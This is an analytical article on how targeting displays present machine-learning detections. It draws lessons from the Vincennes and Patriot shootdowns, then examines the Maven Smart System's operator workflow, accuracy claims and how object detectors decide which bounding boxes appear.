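# How Targeting Displays Show Machine-Learning Detections, and What Air-Defense Displays Taught

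## What air-defense displays got wrong

A targeting display shows a person the objects that sensors have found so that the person can decide what to do about them. In newer military software, a machine-learning model finds the objects in a satellite image or a drone's video. For each detection, the model outputs a location in the picture, a class label such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each detection. An operator (an analyst, a gunner or a targeting officer) then accepts the detection, rejects it or passes it on. Only some displays show the confidence score, which they print beside the label.

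Air-defense crews have worked with similar displays for decades. Their screens show aircraft and missiles already sorted by type, and someone has a few minutes, sometimes only one, to decide whether to trust the sorting. Official inquiries examined the worst failures almost second by second, and at least some of their findings are public. The two most relevant cases are the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 and the two friendly aircraft that US Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003.

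### Tracks, symbols and the operator

An air-defense radar gives its crew echoes rather than a picture of an aircraft. A computer joins the echoes into a track, which is a running record of one object's position, course, speed and altitude, kept under a single number. The screen shows the track as a small symbol with a line pointing in the object's direction of travel. The symbol indicates a category, usually friendly, hostile or unknown, with some intermediate categories such as "assumed enemy".

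Air-defense systems identify aircraft partly through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which the ship or battery sends a query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. The codes come in several modes. Airliners answer in Mode III, but military aircraft can too. Only an encrypted mode comes close to proving that an aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is also ambiguous, since it could mean an enemy, a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

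The computer keeps the tracks, and most of the time the operator supervises. The operator selects a track ("hooks" it, in Navy terms) to read its details, corrects its category if necessary, and reports to whoever has the authority to fire.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes after its radar picked up the airliner, the ship destroyed it with two missiles, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, an air-defense system then new to combat, which recorded the whole engagement on tape. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, compared the tapes with the crew's recollections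 and found that they disagreed.

An operator marked the track "unknown assumed enemy" as the airliner crossed the coast, as standing orders required ships in the Gulf to do for every track out of Iran. Within about three minutes the crew had identified it as an F-14 fighter. The identification supervisor had hooked the track as it left the runway and queried it from a separate IFF readout. That readout picked up replies from a set range, which did not move with the hooked symbol. For almost 90 seconds the range stayed on the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. The readout showed a Mode II code, 1100, that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent it, since the atmosphere was carrying signals unusually far that day. The ship's main computer, which tied every IFF reply to a particular track,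 only ever held a Mode III code for this aircraft.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" onto the track on the four large screens, each 42 inches square, that gave the captain and senior officers their shared picture. A tag could hold 24 characters of free text, and a guess looked the same there as a fact. Nothing on the ship could have measured the aircraft's type. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but the tag stayed on the screens. A sailor had already looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's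 *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the room, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

The airliner climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But in about the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture, called out that it was descending, and the captain believed this when he fired. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. An individual console could, but only as a current figure in a block with course, speed, bearing, range and the IFF codes. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to compare that figure with the last one from memory, while the ship heeled in a hard turn at 30 knots and books slid off the desks. Fogarty's team suggested that the coordinator might have swapped the altitude and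 range fields, or read out range figures without labeling them, which his listeners took for altitudes. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

The track number changed as well. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which had the same aircraft on radar, reported it as 4131, and the computers correctly merged the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British warship's data link used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one console on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The investigation found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once and concluded that no track crossover had occurred. Someone could still have looked up 4474 by mistake and read off the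 wrong aircraft's altitude, which could explain the phantom descent. But nothing in the findings ties the altitude calls to that number, and the coordinator remembered that the number had changed.

Two crew members on the Sides took the same aircraft for a pilgrimage flight. The ship's captain saw it at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The comparison is not quite fair, because the airliner was not heading for the Sides, but it does suggest that someone not already expecting an F-14 could reach the right answer from the data.

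### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In Patriot, a US Army system of ground radars and interceptor missiles, the computer does much more of the sorting. It classifies each track by flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers IFF (identification friend or foe) signals. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

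Late on 22 March 2003, days into the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to respond. They queried the track, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry into the Patriot battery's shootdown of the jet. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria meant to cover such missiles worldwide, and these were so broad that a jet descending to land met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power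 failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information about the surrounding airspace. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

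John Hawley describes the second shootdown in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's human-factors review of the shootdowns. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten in the moment, so the first launcher to come ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile at the expected location and detected a Navy F-18 instead.

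Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to meet a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where almost anything inbound was a target. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. There the engagement logic was "brittle", meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases, and the crew had few chances to influence it. He also thinks the crew's job was close to unreasonable. The general who asked for the Army's review described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are poor at staying alert through long stretches of boredom so that they can act when needed. Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not a disinterested judge. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached much the same view. It concluded that crews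 had been trained to trust largely automatic software in a war where friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1.

The Army has since taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when a test departed from its script.

### How much of it was the display

The displays were less at fault than brief accounts suggest, at least according to the inquiries. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation rated the performance of Aegis as excellent and added that a captain relying on the computer's data alone might not have fired. It attributed much of the error to stress and to what its medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment," in which the coordinator, once convinced that he was watching an F-14, distorted what he saw to fit that belief. General George Crist of Central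 Command also faulted the senior air-warfare officer, who did not look at the correct, rising altitude on the console in front of him.

The reviewing officers disagreed about what had been decisive. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that, and he did not think the F-14 label was critical either, because without it the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe meant this as a defense of the crew, but it also implies that no evidence available in those minutes was likely to change the "assumed hostile" classification.

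Even so, Fogarty and Crowe asked in the same documents for changes to the displays. Fogarty wanted the option of showing altitude on the large screens and an IFF readout that would follow the hooked track. Crowe wanted the words "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact, and some way for a captain to pick out vital data without looking back and forth between screens. The IFF readout seems the clearest case of bad design, since it gave an attentive operator false information. The altitude fault is less clear-cut, because a trend arrow might have prevented the error but the correct altitude was already displayed.

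The display's role is even harder to isolate in the Patriot case. The British board named eight contributory factors, including classification criteria, rules of engagement and airspace routing, but the display was not among them. Central Command stressed the failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news report, says Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. Ivor Caplin (2004), the British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Defense Science Board did find that Patriot's displays, operating philosophy, protocols and software were a poor match for the war, but its public summary names no particular fault in the displays. The case against the displays is therefore mostly inferred from what the crew had in front of them.

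### Three errors to look for

What carries over from these cases to newer displays is a set of three design errors.

One error was showing a category without its uncertainty. The "F-14" label on the large screen was based on a single stray IFF reply and an expectation. The anti-radiation missile symbol meant only that the track had met some very broad criteria, but a crew would naturally take it to mean much more. The published accounts of both cases mention nothing on the screen that marked the identification as uncertain.

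Another mistake is making acceptance the default, so that an operator who does nothing, or just carries on, confirms the classification. Patriot's automatic mode is a pure example. On the Vincennes, the default came from doctrine, under which the aircraft remained an assumed enemy until somebody proved otherwise. In the last two minutes, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator kept pressing the wrong buttons on the weapons console, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. None of the prompts in the investigation's timeline concerned what the target was.

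The last problem is that the displays hid a track's history. The Vincennes crew could not see at a glance that the aircraft had climbed throughout, that its track number had changed, or where the F-14 tag had come from. The record of which sensor or person produced a piece of information, and when, is called its provenance. The Tornado began to match the missile criteria only when it started to descend, so a view of its earlier flight might have raised doubt that it was a missile. The Navy later developed decision displays that added a track's history.

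### A vocabulary for operators' errors

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, names the ways a detector can be right or wrong. If enemy missiles are the signal, engaging one is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and engaging anything else is a false alarm. When real targets are rare, a large share of the alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is very low. By the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003. It also had two false alarms, both of which brought down a friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so the false-alarm rate was about one in 20,000, but false alarms made up two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 percent.

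Two further quantities separate how well someone can tell targets from non-targets and how willing they are to say "target". With *H* for the share of real targets accepted, *F* for the share of non-targets accepted, and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve, the usual definitions are:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

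Suppose one analyst accepts 90 of 100 real tanks and 10 of 100 trucks that the software has labelled "tank". Another accepts 98 of the tanks and 30 of the trucks. Their sensitivities are nearly identical, at 2.56 and 2.58, but the criterion is 0 for the cautious analyst and about −0.76 for the eager one. A display that makes people accept more boxes may catch more tanks without helping anyone tell tanks from trucks, and counting hits alone will not reveal this. In the Tornado's case, tighter missile criteria would mostly have moved the criterion. Working IFF codes and a link to headquarters would have raised sensitivity by giving the crew more evidence.

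Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence. For example, an analyst might forward a detection labelled "launcher" without opening a second image that shows it is a crane. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. Experiments have measured automation bias in several settings. The usual military example is the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, but it fits imperfectly because the crew had been taught to trust the computer and had little else to check.

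Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator relies on an aid and how reliable the aid is in the case at hand. A well-calibrated Patriot crew would have let the system run against a salvo of ballistic missiles, where Hawley thinks too much human intervention does harm. The same crew would have questioned the system about a lone track near a friendly airbase. The actual Patriot crews believed the computer when it was wrong. On the Vincennes, the computer had the correct altitude and IFF code but the crew believed one another instead, so advice to trust the machine less would not have helped Flight 655.

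### Written rules and learned classifiers

The computers on these consoles classified tracks by rules that people had written. One rule in the Vincennes's system, HIFASTTHR, marked an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, at 55,000 feet or above, and moving at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Anyone can read that rule and work out what will trigger it. The airliner, at about 380 knots and never above 13,500 feet, was too slow and too low to do so. The British board could likewise examine Patriot's missile criteria and find them too loose.

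A learned classifier contains no such written rule. Its engineers give a model many labelled examples, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The model then scores a new image for each category it was trained on, and the display usually shows the category with the highest score. Nobody can tell from the internal numbers why the model labelled a truck as a tank. Engineers can measure how often that happens on test images, but the result is a reliable guide only if wartime conditions resemble the test. A change in conditions, such as snow, a new camera or a vehicle missing from the training images, is called distribution shift, and it can multiply errors without changing how the display looks. Written rules can also fail in new conditions, as the Tornado case showed, but an engineer can find the faulty line and tighten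 it. The remedies for a learned model are to retrain it or to change the display threshold, the score below which the screen leaves a detection out.

A learned classifier attaches a number to its output, which at least gives designers something they can use to show doubt. HIFASTTHR provided no such number because a track either met the rule or did not.

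## How operators work with detections in Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the main program the US military uses to display detections from its machine-learning classifiers. The data-analytics company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon. Operators use it to search imagery, propose targets and assign weapons to them, all on one map.

Much of how operators work with detections in Maven Smart System is secret. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that reporters have for years been unable to get information about the project through public-records requests. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army developed the software but deliberately left out its details because units were using it in operations. Public knowledge comes mostly from official demonstrations, Palantir's material and a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter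 Katrina Manson. Many of the people who have described the system helped build it, bought it or sell it.

### Recognition models and display software

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, distinguishes between two things people call "Maven." Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 and produces, among other things, computer-vision models, meaning classifiers for images and video. Maven Smart System is the software that gathers those models' detections, along with many other kinds of data, and displays them. For several years, separate offices ran the two. From 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the military, handled the vision models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the software licenses.

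The separation between model and software matters because their faults need different fixes. If a model labels a crane "launcher", engineers can retrain the model. If the label was right last week but the vehicle has since left, and the operator cannot tell how old the picture is, the fault is in the software and retraining will not fix it. The Vincennes had the second kind of problem. Its computer held the correct altitude, but the large screens could not show it in real time.

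Maven Smart System also accepts detections from models that Project Maven did not make. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which another company's AI found the objects and Maven Smart System took in the detections. Probasco adds that users can choose which algorithms to run on their data. Two boxes on the same map could therefore come from models with different error rates.

### From a white dot to a yellow box

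Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven until late 2021, wanted AI to go through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. For an early demonstration, his side paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared.

The first real deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017, went badly. Manson explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The model assessed each video frame separately, so an object's marker flickered when the model found the object in one frame and missed it in the next. The model also picked up far too much, and the operators soon disconnected it. The Maven team then sent someone who knew how drone analysts work to sit with them and adjust how the detections looked. One choice was whether to mark a detection with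 a box or a solid blob. A blob could cover whatever a person was carrying on one shoulder, possibly a weapon, while a box left it visible.

The analysts did become somewhat more accepting of Maven. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But according to Kraus's review of Manson's book, more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at this stage.

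These early detections appeared in whatever video software a unit already had. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that Cukor wanted a dedicated map on which an operator could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Cukor had hoped Google would build it, but Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir's prototype, one of several, became Maven Smart System.

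In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the software for targeting. It did much of this in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which brought soldiers together with programmers and testers. Each exercise started with basic simulations and built up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they could change the interface within months of a complaint.

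After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe and used the system to find Russian equipment. The models had not been trained for snow or for the tanks they now had to find, so the companies that made them gathered new satellite images and retrained them overnight. By May the Americans were regularly passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. They avoided the word "target" because it might imply that the United States had entered the war. They passed 70 points on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

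### One vehicle on the screen

We can trace how one object moves through the software from public accounts, though they come from different years and versions. Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle, possibly a missile launcher, at the edge of a wood.

The photograph is one of many feeds, which also include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before the software existed, analysts collected this material from unconnected systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, although that sounds more like an impression than a measurement.

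A vision model searches the photograph, and the software marks each detection with a labeled yellow box. Operators can open the image from the shared map. Probasco describes this step as highlighting images for analysts to review, and its main effect is to guide where they look first. If the model misses a launcher, no box appears, and someone working through the boxes may never look at that part of the image.

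After the AI labels a detection, analysts remain responsible for validating the label, according to CSIS, which writes that the software makes this "quick and straightforward". One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." CSIS does not say what an analyst has to look at before confirming, whether a second person checks, or what happens to a detection that nobody reviews.

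Without the model's error rate, or a count of how many wrong labels the officer caught, we can't tell whether that quotation describes automation bias or good practice. If the model was right 99 times in 100 on that kind of image, an analyst who looked properly at each one would still accept nearly all of them. With the Somalia models, accepting labels in the same way would have passed on more errors than targets.

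There is also some evidence that operators have a healthy doubt about the algorithms. Probasco reports that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed a drop in accuracy, and that soldiers who saw changing weather degrade an algorithm's performance went to its developers to improve it. This is encouraging, and more than the Patriot crews of 2003 were trained to do. It is easier in an exercise, though, because the organizers know where the practice targets are, so soldiers can find out that a label was wrong, and an engineer is often in the same room. In a war, an operator may not find out for weeks, if ever, whether a label was right.

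Once someone has confirmed the label, the vehicle can be the subject of a target nomination, a formal proposal to attack an object or place. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers had to determine each object's location, filter out anything that was not a lawful target and rank the rest by priority. The packages sent to Ukraine, which give some idea of what a nomination can contain, often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location.

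Next, the software helps the user choose a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects the detected target, sees which aircraft or other strike assets are nearby, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose candidates and rank them. The order depends on which measure gets priority. For example, a drone 60 kilometers away flying at 300 kilometers an hour would arrive in 12 minutes, while a jet 150 kilometers away flying at 900 kilometers an hour would arrive in 10, so the jet would rank first by time even though the drone is closer. How the algorithm weighs the three measures is not public.

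This ranking of aircraft assumes that the target has been identified correctly. A computer can calculate time, distance and fuel fairly exactly, but none of them helps establish whether the vehicle is a launcher. A doubtful label could easily seem more certain when it appears beside a neat table of aircraft, though nobody seems to have published a test of this in Maven.

The request then goes up for approval. Probasco describes it moving digitally through the chain of command, while CSIS, working from later demonstrations, writes that the user can order the strike from the same screen used to choose the asset. These accounts may describe the same process at different levels of detail, since the person at the screen in a demonstration could be the one with the authority to approve the strike. In both accounts, a person must act before a weapon is used, unlike in Patriot's automatic mode.

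Even so, people do less of the work than they used to. When Manson visited the system's developers in 2023 and 2024, their diagram of the decision cycle showed six points where a human took part. She told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of those points and that the human was becoming a supervisor at another. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson also notes that officials like to promise "a human in the loop", while the Pentagon's written policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which could mean something closer to supervision.

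After the strike, the user watches the result through the same sensor feeds, and analysts assess the damage and store their assessments in the system. According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, the whole sequence used to involve eight or nine separate systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the AI chief's looser count of "six, eight, ten". Combining the systems removes copying errors, which matters because a mistyped coordinate can kill people. It may also remove times when someone had to look at a detection again to pass it on.

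### How big it is and how anyone knows

Officials, Palantir and reporters have published many numbers about Maven, nearly all about volume or speed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) covers the most recent official ones. Manson's own text in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* gives the claims about targets per day. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the boldest claim about planning time, which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made on television in October 2026.

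| Claim | Period | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 data sources at Central Command, which covers the Middle East | 2024 | Manson's reporting, cited by CSIS | A count of feeds; industry sources say it has grown since |
| About 20 people matching a cell of more than 2,000 | Exercises up to early 2024 | Probasco | Interviews and a visit to one exercise; no measurements given |
| About 50,000 users, then more than 100,000 | January and September 2026 | James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, in Harper | A statement at a conference |
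| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days with Maven's help | Iran war, 2026 | Cameron Stanley, in Harper | A statement at a conference |
| From under 100 targets a day to 1,000, then 5,000 | Before and after computer vision, then language models | An unnamed NGA official, in Manson | The official's estimate of what US forces are able to hit |
| Planning 1,000 strikes: from 50 people in two weeks to one person in four hours | October 2026 | Shyam Sankar, in Stan | A television interview |

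The most widely repeated claim compares the staffing of the 18th Airborne Corps's exercise cell with that of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. Probasco writes that the corps's smaller cell matched the Iraq cell's performance, but she does not say whether she measured performance by targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The Iraq cell was also fighting a war, while the corps's cell worked mostly with simulations and practice targets. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity, but it is quoting Probasco's paper, so it does not provide independent evidence. A large reduction in staff is still very plausible, given how much of the old work consisted of fetching data.

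The daily target figures mix what the military could do with what it did. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war, but no public evidence shows a day near 5,000. A strike "with Maven's help" also doesn't mean that a vision model found the target. Some targets will have been on lists that planners drew up before the war, and Manson herself cautions that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

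Sankar's four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each. But he was describing planning, which may mean matching aircraft and weapons to targets that somebody has already checked. Sankar sells the product, and he gave no source for the comparison.

The growth in users is better supported, because separate figures are consistent. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported in May 2024 that a contract was meant to bring in thousands of users at five of the Pentagon's combatant commands, its regional and functional headquarters. A year later the total was reportedly above 20,000. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which would give about 50,000 by January 2026, matching Mazol's figure. These figures don't distinguish people who validate detections every day from account holders who rarely use the system.

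The count will probably keep rising. In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the software become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The memo also moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The change was due by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, but public reports do not make clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. On 1 October the Marine Corps began giving accounts to authorized people at every level of the commands it covers. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, puts the ceiling on Palantir's contract at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

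This growth changes who uses the display. The early users were a small group in one corps who had engineers sitting beside them and learned from experience when an algorithm was performing poorly. Most of the 100,000 users will know the models only through what the screen shows.

### How often the detections are right

Public accuracy figures are few and old. According to the figure from Somalia in 2017 and 2018, more than half of the detections were wrong. The best-known comparison is from 2024, when Manson reported for Bloomberg that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven's algorithms about 60 percent, with worse results in snow. Since then, the companies have retrained the models many times and image recognition has improved a great deal, so 60 percent is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have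 published a newer figure. Harper's report of Stanley and Mazol's remarks about the system in September 2026 included the numbers of targets and users but no error rate.

The two old figures also measure different things. "More than half of the detections were wrong" describes the boxes on the screen, and an operator needs that number to decide how carefully to check the next one. "Correct 60 percent of the time" is vaguer. If it means that the algorithm recognized 60 of every 100 real tanks, it doesn't show how many of the algorithm's boxes contained no tank.

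The error rates of 16 percent for analysts and 40 percent for algorithms were measured separately, but the military has analysts and algorithms work together. The pair could make fewer errors than the analysts alone if the analysts and algorithms erred on different images, or more if the analysts tended to accept whatever the algorithms marked.

### What language models add

Since late 2024 the software has also included large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. In March 2026 Manson told Bateman that these models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets in the imagery.

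The most obvious addition lets an operator ask a question instead of building a search. For example, an operator might type "which of these launchers have moved since yesterday?" and get an answer in a sentence or two. Palantir documents seen by CSIS describe tools for asking about uploaded documents, setting up assistants that can draw on an organization's own information, and building new functions without writing code. Another tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a slow legal job that has little to do with detections.

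Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson about two uses of language models that come closer to targeting. A model can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. It can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. Palantir showed something similar in a 2023 demonstration, in which an analyst asked an assistant about a battlefield, received several proposed plans and carried one forward in the same window. The scenario was fictional and illustrated features the company was still planning. Batir's account is better evidence that such functions exist, but it does not show how often people use them or how good the plans are.

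Patterns across thousands of detections could be very useful, since no analyst can hold that many in mind, but they also carry over errors from the detections and make them harder to see. Suppose a vision model reports 5,000 vehicles in a month and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. An analyst who opens a single detection might notice that the launcher is a crane, but one who reads "launcher activity has doubled near the river" sees none of the 500 mistakes and cannot tell whether they are spread evenly or are mostly near the river. The "F-14" tag on the Vincennes was a small example of the same problem. Public descriptions of Maven do not cover whether its assistants link each statement back to the detections behind it.

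The models behind these functions changed during 2026. They had been Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. A BBC report of 5 October, published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), said that the whole Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

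On 11 October, Sankar gave the current list for the whole department: models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with published weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. For Maven in particular, Michael mentioned only OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he said users liked much better than Claude, and xAI's Grok, which they found "way faster". Michael was in the middle of a legal fight with Anthropic, and he did not compare how often each model gets the facts of a battlefield right. Sankar also said that the people who build applications choose which model goes into them. Two headquarters using different models could therefore ask the same question about the same detections and get different answers, and the reason would not be obvious on either screen.

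### What the screen shows about doubt

No public description establishes whether Maven's display shows a confidence score beside the yellow box, the most important information for comparing it with the air-defense consoles. The models presumably produce a score, but the software could print it as a number, turn it into a color, use it only to decide which boxes to draw, or let each unit choose.

It is nearly as unclear whether the display shows the age of the data. The packages for Ukraine often carried a time stamp, but that does not establish whether an operator in 2026 can see at a glance that one box comes from live video and the box next to it from a photograph taken three days ago. The two could look identical on a single map that combines well over a hundred feeds.

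In the demonstrations, a user deciding how to strike sees several options side by side, with the figures that distinguish them, but for the earlier step of identifying the object, the public accounts mention one label in one box. If the model gave "launcher" 0.48 and "crane" 0.45, nothing in those accounts suggests that the operator would see "crane" as an alternative. It is also unclear whether an analyst who opens an image can see that a previous analyst rejected a label.

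All of this could exist without being public. The demonstrations are unclassified, short, and meant to impress people. The software also adapts its interface to each user's role and clearance, so an analyst may well see scores and dates that are missing from the screen of the commander who approves the strike. That would repeat the split on the Vincennes between the large shared screens and the individual consoles.

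Maven appears to keep good records. People familiar with it told Manson that every piece of data carries a tag, so investigators could later trace a decision through each step. Aegis also kept excellent records, which were most useful to investigators afterwards. Maven's tags also mean that the software already holds much of the provenance an operator would want.

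## How a detector decides which boxes appear

Public accounts of Maven do not explain how its vision models produce a set of yellow boxes from a satellite photograph. But most object detectors follow similar steps, and nearly every step discards something, so the operator sees only what is left.

### From image to box

A detector starts with candidate regions, rectangles of various sizes and shapes spread over the image. There may be thousands, nearly all on empty ground. Some detectors use one stage to propose promising regions and another to classify them, while others do both at once.

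For each candidate rectangle, the model scores every category in its training data and keeps the highest-scoring one as the label, along with its score. It also adjusts the rectangle's edges to fit the object more closely. A score of 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean the model is right 70 percent of the time.

A single truck usually produces several overlapping candidates, so the software has to remove duplicates. It measures overlap with a ratio called intersection over union (IoU):

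IoU = area that two boxes share ÷ total area that they cover

The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any box that overlaps it by more than a set limit (often an IoU of 0.5), and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Suppose two boxes are the same size and one sits a fifth of a width to the side of the other. The area they share is two-thirds of the total area they cover, an IoU of 0.67, so the software deletes the lower-scoring box. This is correct if both boxes surround the same truck. But two launchers parked close together can also produce boxes that overlap heavily, and the screen may then show only one launcher. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip this step.

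Finally, the software applies the display threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a detection that scores 0.51 gets a box and one that scores 0.49 does not.

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an older military system that searched radar images for a Scud missile launcher. A detector computed a statistic for each point in the image, and a second program grouped the points above a user-set threshold into regions. A third program was supposed to classify the regions, but there were too few images to train it. The same threshold applied to all the flights and produced from 0 to 51 regions per image.

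The researchers drew boxes around only the four highest-scoring regions in each image, because earlier studies suggested that operators would not tolerate more than four false alarms. Fixing the number of boxes made the score threshold vary from image to image. The fifth-highest-scoring region in a busy image could go unmarked even if it scored higher than a region that got a box in a quiet one.

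### An object just below the threshold

Suppose camouflage netting lowers a launcher's score to 0.49 when the threshold is 0.50. No box appears, and the operator sees only woodland. The screen would look the same if the model had scored that patch 0.01, or if no model had searched the image. An analyst who knew about the 0.49 might zoom in or ask for another photograph, but the display gives them no reason to.

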